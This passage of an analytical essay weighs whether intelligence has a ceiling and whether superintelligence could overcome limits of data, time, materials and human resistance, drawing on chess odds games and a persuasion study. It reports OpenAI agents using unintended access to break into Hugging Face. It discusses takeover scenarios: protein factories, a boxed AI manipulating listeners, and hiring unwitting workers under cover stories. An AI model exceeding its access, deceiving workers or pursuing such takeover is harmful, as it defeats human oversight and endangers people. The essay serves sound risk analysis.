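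So Alexander is right that intelligence is a good enough concept for the argument, and one AI system can be more intelligent than another. But he uses these findings mainly to show that intelligence can rise. He points out that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop at the human level, but nobody has shown that it will continue far above that level either. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, described an earlier round of this argument, over whether successive GPT models would in the limit be able to do all the intellectual work that humans do. Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Alexander by its abilities.

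### Are humans already universal reasoners?

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more fundamental reason to expect a limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood.

David Deutsch starts from a result in the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Improving a universal machine can therefore make it faster or give it more memory, but can't widen the range of things it can compute. Deutsch thinks that creating explanations has a similar threshold and that humans have crossed it, which makes them "universal explainers". An idea that an AI could have but no human could ever grasp, even with unlimited time and any tools, would have to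 lie beyond the reach of a universal explainer. Deutsch regards belief in such ideas as little better than belief in the supernatural.

If he is right, the analogy between humans and chimpanzees fails, because humans and any possible AI are above the threshold and chimpanzees are below it. The argument is a direct objection to Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence.

It's less clear that the argument should reassure anyone. Deutsch allows that machines could be faster and have more memory, and those differences can be enormous. Karnofsky, for example, assumes that running one human-level AI requires 10^14 arithmetic operations per second. A person with pencil and paper could in principle do the same calculation, but at one operation per second, she would need about three million years to reproduce one second of the machine's thinking, and she wouldn't necessarily understand the result.

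Some mathematical proofs are too long for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle a problem about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. A person could check any single step, but reading the whole file at 1,500 characters a minute would take about 250,000 years.

Deutsch can answer that people extend their own speed and memory with computers, as these mathematicians did. This is a fair reply for a proof, which can wait while someone writes a program to check it. It is weaker for a contest, where the human slows the machine down and can follow only a summary of what it is doing. Copying increases the AI's advantage, because a trained AI can be copied easily, while each human surgeon needs more than a decade of training.

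The premise is also open to doubt. Turing's theorem is about computation, and nobody has proved a comparable theorem about explanation. Humans can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once, so in practice we might be unable to understand a theory that required holding fifty, even if each part was simple. Even if the premise is true, Deutsch has ruled out only thoughts that humans could never have. Other systems could still reach the same ideas a thousand years before humans do.

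### How much room is there above the human range?

A more modest objection is that humans are already close to the best possible performance on the tasks that matter. The room for improvement above the best human performance is often called headroom. Noughts and crosses, for example, has no headroom, because an attentive child can learn never to lose, and a superintelligence could then do no better than draw against her.

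Kelly asks, in effect, why thinking in general couldn't be like noughts and crosses. One answer, which Bostrom gives in *Superintelligence*, is that humans are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because they started one soon after they became able to. Evolution also had to make brains that could pass through a birth canal and run on the food a forager could find. These constraints are unrelated to the limits of thought, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped evolution right at the maximum. This is a reason to expect that a mind could be more intelligent than a human's, but it doesn't show by how much.

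Games give more direct evidence. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack played in tournaments at about the level of an ordinary club player. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If human champions had been near the limit of chess skill, programs should have stalled soon after that, but they kept improving until no human could compete.

Go programs moved through the top of the human range much faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. In 2017 DeepMind published results for AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. People had studied Go for well over two thousand years and still had much to discover about it.

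Mathematics looks similar so far. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) recalls that OpenAI described its models as good at grade-school mathematics only three years before it announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI says its models needed 88 hours. The solution is the company's own claim, and one problem doesn't show ability across the whole field. But this record is hard to reconcile with a limit at the level of a good student, or even a good professional.

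Chess, Go and mathematics suit AI because they have clear right and wrong answers, and a system can get feedback millions of times without waiting for the outside world. The same essay argues that AI is weaker where results are slow or messy. Headroom also depends on the task. No amount of intelligence will predict a fair coin toss, and a perfect forecaster would still struggle to say whether it will rain in Paris six weeks from now, because tiny measurement errors grow so quickly. For many skills that matter in catastrophe scenarios, such as persuading a general or running a long deception, there is no equivalent of Go's 100–0 result, and the headroom could be large or small.

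A low limit on intelligence would not by itself remove the danger. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) sets out the standard argument for existential risk and looks for holes in it. She writes that rapid destruction could come through "exceptional heights of intelligence", or through highly destructive ideas available to minds only mildly beyond our own. A low limit would rule out only the first possibility. The danger would then depend on whether such ideas exist just out of human reach, which nobody knows.

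### Brains and computers compared

Comparing the brain with computer hardware gives another indication of how far intelligence might exceed the human level. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the circuits in a modern chip switch billions of times a second. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second, compared with about 200,000 kilometres per second for signals in optical fibre.

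Bostrom points out that the speed of signals affects how large a single mind can be. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a signal has 5 milliseconds to cross it. In that time, a nerve signal travels 60 centimetres and a signal in optical fibre travels 1,000 kilometres. By this measure, one artificial mind could fill a data centre, or several in neighbouring cities, and its parts could still communicate as quickly as those of a nervous system 60 centimetres across.

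The brain is much more energy-efficient. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, though his plausible range ran from 10^13 to 10^17. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second and draws up to 700 watts, or 35 times as much power as a brain. But developers can give an AI system far more power than a brain can use. A data centre that draws 200 megawatts uses as much power as 10 million brains.

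These ratios don't measure differences in intelligence. Neurons are slow, but about 86 billion of them work in parallel. A chip's circuits switch ten million times faster than a neuron, but a language model needs a huge number of steps to produce a single word. Current models write perhaps tens of words a second, while a person speaks two or three. The ratios do show that the limits on human brains are biological and that computers have different limits.

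### What could set the ceiling

Even if the theoretical maximum is very high, AI might never get near it. Ord notes that the upper limit on an AI's capability could be conceptual or practical, and a practical limit might stop progress long before a conceptual one mattered.

He illustrates a plateau with a standard equation for growth that eventually levels off. If *A* is the capability of AI, then

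dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where *k* sets the initial pace and *K* is the height of the ceiling. When *A* is small compared with *K*, the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

The equation also shows why it is hard to detect a ceiling in advance. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, k(1 − A/K). If capability today is 1, a ceiling of 100 makes growth 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, and a ceiling of 10,000 makes it 0.01% slower. Measurements of AI progress are far too imprecise to distinguish these cases, even though one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other. A long run of steady progress is therefore good evidence that the ceiling isn't very close, but poor evidence of how far away it is.

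One possible cause of the plateau is a limit on intelligence, a point past which thinking better is impossible, as in noughts and crosses. Another is a limit on resources. *The Korea Times* piece puts the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect this year at roughly $760 billion. Seven more doublings would bring that to about $97 trillion, close to the world economy's current annual output, so progress that depends on ever-larger budgets must eventually slow.

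Hardware also has limits. At room temperature, the laws of physics require at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules to erase one bit of information in an ordinary computer. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each arithmetic operation, over 200 million times as much. One operation involves erasing many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but it's still very large. Hardware may reach a practical limit long before this physical one. The Korea Times cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

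Better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, but only up to a limit. Mathematicians know that limit for some problems. Any procedure that sorts a list of 1,000 items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 8,977, so even an unlimited intellect could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by at most about 5%. Nobody has found a comparable limit for training AI, so better algorithms might make it twice as efficient or a million times as efficient.

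Training data could run short as well, since people have written a limited amount of text. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by generating its own games, which works when the rules determine who won. It is much harder to see how a model could generate reliable data about, say, the side effects of a new drug.

Finally, progress could stall well below any ceiling. Ord shows mathematically that capability can rise without limit only if growth is positive at every level along the way, which he calls the positivity condition. If growth falls to zero at even one level, the process stops there. Suppose that AI systems became excellent at writing code but couldn't judge which research ideas were worth testing, and that they needed this skill to build better successors. Self-improvement would then stop until people supplied that judgment.

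This is probably the best version of the case for a ceiling. Unlike what Kelly and Deutsch argue, it requires only that some obstacle stop progress, even if minds far more intelligent than ours are possible. Its weakness is that the obstacle may be temporary. Developers who run out of one input have a strong incentive to find a substitute, and a five-year stall is very different from a limit. Ord himself allows that capability might level off only many orders of magnitude above where it started.

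### The choice of scale

Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure progress. Chess has an unusually clear scale, the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed to predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. At *d* = 400 this comes to 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. At *d* = 800 it comes to 100/101, or 100 to 1. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

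Suppose a chess program starts out equal to an opponent who never improves, gains exactly 100 rating points a year, and plays that opponent every year.

| Year | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same program's progress looks different depending on the measure. The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score rises rapidly but soon flattens out. The score flattens because it cannot exceed 100%, so the plateau does not show that the program has hit a ceiling. Benchmarks that report the percentage of correct answers have the same defect.

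Intelligence is harder to put on a scale than skill at a game, because there is no single game to measure it by. An IQ score is a person's rank among other people, converted into points. On the usual scale, an IQ of 200 would mean about one person in 80 billion, which is roughly ten times the number of people alive, so the scale can't measure the superhuman intelligence that the dispute is about. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, avoids that problem by comparing models with one another. But it has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that a model with a score of 160 is twice as intelligent as one with a score of 80.

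A claim that AI will be "1,000 times smarter" than humans is incomplete without a scale. If it meant odds of 1,000 to 1 at chess, the AI would lead by 1,200 Elo points, about the gap between a new grandmaster and a casual club player. That is a crushing advantage at chess, but it gives the grandmaster no particular advantage in an argument.

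## What can intelligence not do without data, time and materials?

Some critics think that greater intelligence adds little power. They expect the need for data, time and materials to limit even minds far above the human level, if such minds are possible, much as it limits people.

### Experiments

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker wrote that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and that running an algorithm faster cannot replace this process. An AI that had read the whole internet would still have only a finite amount of data.

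Chemistry shows why even a mind that knew all the relevant laws of physics would need to experiment. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in a material, and in principle it determines most of what a chemist wants to know. But an exact solution is out of reach for all but the smallest systems. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons. On a coarse grid with 10 steps in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so an exact description of all 28 together requires about

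1,000^28 = 10^84 numbers.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so no ordinary computer could even store the description.

Physicists use approximations instead, which sacrifice accuracy for speed. They often want to know a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which helps determine the colour of an LED. One fast method frequently gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. A better method, GW, can still miss by around 10%, and its running time rises with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If a calculation with 100 electrons takes 100 minutes, one with 1,000 electrons takes about two years, and one with 10,000 takes about 19,000 years. A superintelligence might find a better approximation, but nobody knows whether a fast and accurate one exists for every material.

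The need for data, time and materials matters for some of the best-known stories about AI takeover. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory company and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds the machines that kill everyone. To succeed on the first attempt, the AI would have to predict how molecules nobody has made would behave together. If its predictions were wrong, it would need a laboratory, staff and a cover story, and every further test would give people another chance to notice.

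Yudkowsky replies that critics used to say the same about protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold then predicted the shapes of most proteins well enough to be useful, without solving the Schrödinger equation for any of them. So a problem can have a shortcut even when the exact calculation is hopeless. But DeepMind found this shortcut by training AlphaFold on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about five decades, and no similar archive exists for microscopic factories.

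Intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments someone needs. In a column that News India Times reprinted, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, recalls the race to build an aeroplane in 1903. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his design had worked only as a small model, and the full-sized machine fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda tells the story to show that feedback matters more than brilliance. It also shows how much depends on the time a test takes, because the Wrights could try a new wing in minutes, while a cancer researcher may wait years to learn whether a drug works.

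Testing software takes even less time and material. An AI looking for a security flaw can often run its own copy of a program and attack it thousands of times without anyone noticing. The need for experiments is therefore a serious objection to scenarios in which an AI secretly invents nanotechnology, but not to scenarios in which it hacks computers.

### Prediction

A mind cannot predict some future events, however much data it collects. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics, could not make reliable long-range predictions about chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially.

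Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every day. If the first measurement is off by *e*, the error after *t* days is *e* × 2^t. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *L*, which happens after

T = log2(L/e) days.

Making the measurement a thousand times more precise adds log2(1,000), or about 10, days to the forecast, and making it a million times more precise adds about 20. Adding 100 days requires a measurement about 10^30 times more precise. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns, and the returns are logarithmic for a superintelligence as well as for a human forecaster.

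Real weather forecasts behave roughly like this. They are fairly good for a few days, but after about 10 days the simulations that Heninger and Johnson describe are less accurate than a guess based on historical averages. Heninger (2023) calculates that in pinball, a simpler case, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million and is as large as the disks.

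People may be partly unpredictable for the same reason. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, although nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the point to a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice. The change sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that gets the AI what it wants. This plan would fail if any step depended on a chaotic process. Ordinary manipulation is less fragile, because a fraudster doesn't need to predict exactly what her victim will say. She can watch how he responds and adjust, or move on to someone else.

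Defenders of the warnings mostly accept the mathematics but deny that it protects anyone. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that an AI could face all these limits and still outsmart humanity. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable events. Airlines, for example, can't forecast a storm months ahead, but they can keep spare aircraft and reroute flights on the day.

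Heninger and Johnson also say that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable when its exact course isn't. For example, we can predict that next July will be wet in Mumbai even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a given day. The chaos argument rules out plans that need a long series of exact predictions, but not plans that can be corrected along the way.

### Materials and institutions

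The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how much physical work it can take to carry out an idea. Mukunda uses it to test what a group of geniuses can do. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, employed some of the best physicists in the world but accounted for just 4% of the project's cost, according to a calculation Mukunda credits to the historian Alex Wellerstein.

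That percentage comes from figures in Wellerstein (2013), *The price of the Manhattan Project*: Los Alamos cost about $74 million of the $1.89 billion spent up to the end of 1945, or 3.9%. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the same sums. About 80% of the money went to the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, mainly Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein thinks Germany failed to build a bomb mainly because it never began an industrial programme, and that gaps in its scientists' understanding mattered much less.

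Scientists were essential to the bomb project despite Los Alamos's small share of its cost. Factories without physicists would also have produced nothing, and scientists had to work out how to build the factories. Los Alamos was cheap partly because research costs less than construction. The figure does show that a superintelligence with a perfect bomb design would still have needed years of construction to make a bomb.

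It would also have needed people with authority over land, money and workers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that debates about superintelligence focus on intelligence when power is what matters. Modern humans have bodies and brains much like those of their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools allow them to alter the planet's climate.

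Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which many critics deny. They think people can prevent a very capable system from becoming a very powerful one. For example, an organisation can give an AI access only to what its task requires, or install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically when it crosses a limit.

Their evidence comes mostly from how slowly organisations adopt technology. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Organisations also know much that nobody has written down for an AI to read. A sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor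 had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it much less useful for warning the doctor.

These examples are good evidence that AI will take time to transform hospitals and factories, but weaker evidence about a system trying to cause harm, since it would not wait for regulators or retrain a workforce. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used access that nobody had meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces may have the strongest reasons to give AI systems power directly.

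### The slowest step

Bottlenecks limit even honest work that everyone wants to speed up. If a project takes four months of thinking and six months of laboratory work, an infinitely fast thinker can only shorten it from ten months to six. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern in software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. In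 four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased, but total usage did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still had to do, such as reviewing code before it went into a product. They acknowledge that they could judge software quality only indirectly and that their data exclude most software that companies write for their own use. The bottleneck may also ease as AI takes over reviewing. It protects people only if the AI needs a reviewer, and a swarm writing malicious code can skip review and try the code on its target.

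Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how much such bottlenecks could slow science. He treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and writes the rate of progress as

dZ/dt = ζ Z^φ [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ),

where *Z* is the thing researchers want to improve, such as life expectancy, and *r(j)* is how much work gets done on task *j*. The constants *ζ* and *φ* set how productive research is and whether it becomes easier or harder as *Z* rises. The bottlenecks depend on *θ*. When *θ* is negative, a task that goes badly drags down the whole project, and doing the other tasks brilliantly cannot make up for it.

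In one of his examples, *θ* is −1 and machines account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, those tasks would no longer hold the project back, and progress would be 1.5 times as fast. Moving the money spent on them to the remaining human tasks would multiply the speed by 1.5 again, so progress would be at most 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over some of the human tasks, leaving people only a fraction *ρ* of them, the maximum would become 2.25/*ρ*².

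| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

On these assumptions, the range of tasks an AI can do matters far more than how well it does them. Jones expects large differences between fields. Pure mathematics is almost all thinking, so a superintelligence might speed it up enormously, while particle physics would still need accelerators.

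He has some evidence for setting *θ* near −1. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated a value of about that size for the typical scientific field, although they studied differences among people in research teams rather than machines. He also points out that computers have sped up the arithmetic in economics enormously without a comparable improvement in people's understanding of the economy. However, his results assume a fixed research budget. An AI that earned a lot of money could hire more people for the slow tasks and run more experiments at once, but it couldn't make any one experiment finish sooner.

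### Apes and conquistadors

The case that intelligence gives strong leverage usually starts from history. Grace's account of the standard argument includes the premise that AI systems would gradually gain control because their greater intelligence would give them better access to power and resources than humans have. Yudkowsky and Soares support a similar claim with two comparisons. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do with the forests. And in the sixteenth century, small Spanish forces overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with weapons that their opponents had never seen.

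The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't separate intelligence from what people have learned from one another. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance mainly to accumulated culture. He discusses a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on many problems about space, quantity and cause, but they were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

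Henrich also tells the story of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food while exploring the Australian interior in 1861. Local Aboriginal people lived partly on nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers copied part of the method and ate large amounts of nardoo, but they grew weaker and died. They were as intelligent as the people around them, but they lacked the full method, which had come from generations of trial and error.

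The timing also supports Henrich. People with roughly modern brains have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were few in number and used stone tools. But chimpanzees have not built a civilisation, and access to human books would not enable them to. Individual intelligence seems to have been necessary for human power, and culture multiplied that power over a very long time.

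Unlike an early human, an AI would begin with much of humanity's written knowledge, and it could pass on what it learns by copying files. Human culture took thousands of years to build up partly because every child has to learn it from the start. So Henrich's argument is a reason to doubt that a lone genius could deduce everything for itself, but it also suggests that a large population of AI systems sharing their discoveries could be more formidable. Such a population would still lack knowledge that nobody has written down, as Burke and Wills did.

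The conquests are weaker evidence about intelligence, since nobody has reason to think Hernán Cortés was more intelligent than the Aztec emperor Moctezuma. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He had steel, guns and horses, but he also had tens of thousands of allies from peoples who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed much of the population during the war. Francisco Pizarro reached Peru with fewer than 200 men just after a civil war had divided the Inca empire.

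These conquests do show that a small group can defeat a state with millions of subjects if it has better weapons and exploits its opponents' divisions. But Cortés arrived with steel that European metalworkers had spent centuries improving, so the conquests don't show that such a group could have invented its weapons on the spot. An AI that needed new weapons would first have to overcome the limits on experiments and materials.

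### Being better than rivals

An AI wouldn't have to overcome these limits completely, because its human opponents face them too. If neither of two generals can predict next month's weather, the better general can still win. Chess programs also beat the best human players without playing perfectly. Showing that an AI would not be omniscient therefore doesn't settle who would win, because that depends on how the AI compares with whoever is trying to stop it.

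But humans would start the contest ahead. They already control the power stations, the armies and the buildings that house the AI's computers. They could recover from many small defeats, while an AI caught early might not get a second attempt. A small advantage in planning may not make up for that. Humans might also have capable AI systems of their own.

An AI also wouldn't need a body of its own to act in the physical world. The Manhattan Project supports this point as well as the critics' one. General Leslie Groves ran it by directing about 130,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. An AI with money could similarly pay people to rent warehouses, assemble equipment or post packages, and give each of them an innocent explanation.

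This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Someone who accepts good wages for an ordinary-looking job isn't acting against her interests as she understands them. But Groves had the authority of the US government and nearly $2 billion during a war. An AI acting in secret would have neither, and a project that needed tens of thousands of workers would be very hard to hide. Human workers therefore make small physical projects much easier for an AI, but the obstacle to large ones remains unless a government or a rich company is already cooperating.

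### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a position between these views. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning the benefit of adding a little more of something. *Marginal Revolution's Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Amodei suggests asking of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

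He lists five things that can limit the value of more intelligence. Processes in the outside world, such as cell growth, happen at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too little evidence from accelerators to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and human habits restrict what can be done, and physics sets absolute limits.

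Amodei thinks AI will gradually help researchers overcome many of these limits, but never all of them. Researchers might use AI to invent a way of learning from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or to design a better instrument for collecting data. He therefore predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speed-up. In Jones's example, a speed-up of that size would require AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that human researchers do now.

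Mukunda is sceptical of this estimate because experiments on living things take years. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* makes the opposite objection, that Amodei is too sure the bottlenecks will hold, when AI could apply many times more intellectual labour to them than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. The commenter is right that nobody can rule out a way around a given obstacle, but uncertainty about the limits is not a reason to ignore them.

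Someone can accept that intelligence has diminishing returns and still think AI is dangerous. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him is the same one he described in his optimistic essay. His question about how much intelligence helps with a task also applies to harmful plans, and the answers vary widely. More intelligence probably helps quickly with breaking into computers, where testing is easy and the target is already online. It would help more slowly with designing a new biological weapon, which requires laboratory work, and more slowly still with replacing the world's mines, factories and power stations, which an AI would eventually need to survive without people.

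## How large an advantage have more capable systems shown in practice?

Experiments can partly answer whether greater skill could overcome the head start that people would have against AI. Chess players have tested this directly by giving people extra pieces against programs that no human can beat on equal terms. Researchers have also measured AI's abilities in persuasion, hacking, laboratory biology and forecasting.

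### Chess with a handicap

In odds chess, the stronger side starts with a piece missing. For decades, strong players assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself, and its volunteers have built versions for odds games. By December 2025, these versions had played more than a million games on the website Lichess.

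In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes three matches between the chess engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, both in blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. He drew the third match, in which he had an extra queen and the games were even faster.

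Kaufman later set up a public challenge, which he describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela played without its queen and the human played without a knight, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player who came out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games. Only Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

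People do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which the human had an extra rook and 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average Elo rating of 2166, which is the result expected of a player rated 2321. In blitz games where it also started a rook down, Leela had played at a level of 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The difference of about 600 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about 32.

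An estimate based on these games is that, at the slow speed, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. If that is right, a player rated 2700 with an extra rook would score about 85%. So Leela can't overcome a rook handicap against the best players when they have time, but it can when they have three minutes. The estimate is rough because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength, and only two of the games were at knight odds.

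Leela usually wins these games when its opponents make mistakes, and rarely through one brilliant idea of its own. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess, keeping the position tense matters much more than finding the best moves, even if that means giving up another pawn or two. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook up beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97%, and some people lost with scores of 90–92%.

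This is good evidence that a large material lead does not guarantee safety against a more skilful opponent. But chess leaves out most of what people could do in a real conflict. Leela has complete information about the board, and its opponent cannot ask for help, change the rules or switch off the computer. Losing also has no consequences for Leela. It lost about one in six of the Jerusalem games, and a similar chance of failure would be a serious risk for an AI that had only one chance to seize power.

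### Persuasion

Some stories of AI takeover depend on an AI that can talk people into almost anything. The best test of this so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. They were not told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about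 eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately and found none reliably better than the AI average.

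The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have written in their place. This didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. But when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

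The researchers think the AI's lead came mostly from how many factual claims it could fit into a conversation. It made about 37 normally and 12 when they slowed it down. Accuracy seemed to matter little, because participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones. This is worrying for democratic debate, but fitting many claims into a conversation is a different ability from the one in takeover stories, where an AI understands its listener well enough to find exactly the right words.

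Another experiment measured charitable donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to an AI, and others to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

These results suggest that the AI had a limited advantage in persuasion. About half of the opponents still did not support the proposal after talking to it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. They found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

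The participants were also unusually easy to reach. They had agreed to take part, the researchers paid them for their attention, and only a policy opinion or a pound was at stake. A bank employee has reasons to suspect a strange request to move money, and she can call a colleague. The experiments therefore don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will be little better than trained people at getting someone to act against her own interests. However, an AI can talk to thousands of people at once and may need to persuade only a few of them. It can also talk to the same person again, though Hackenburg and colleagues don't yet know whether repetition makes the effect last.

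### Computer security

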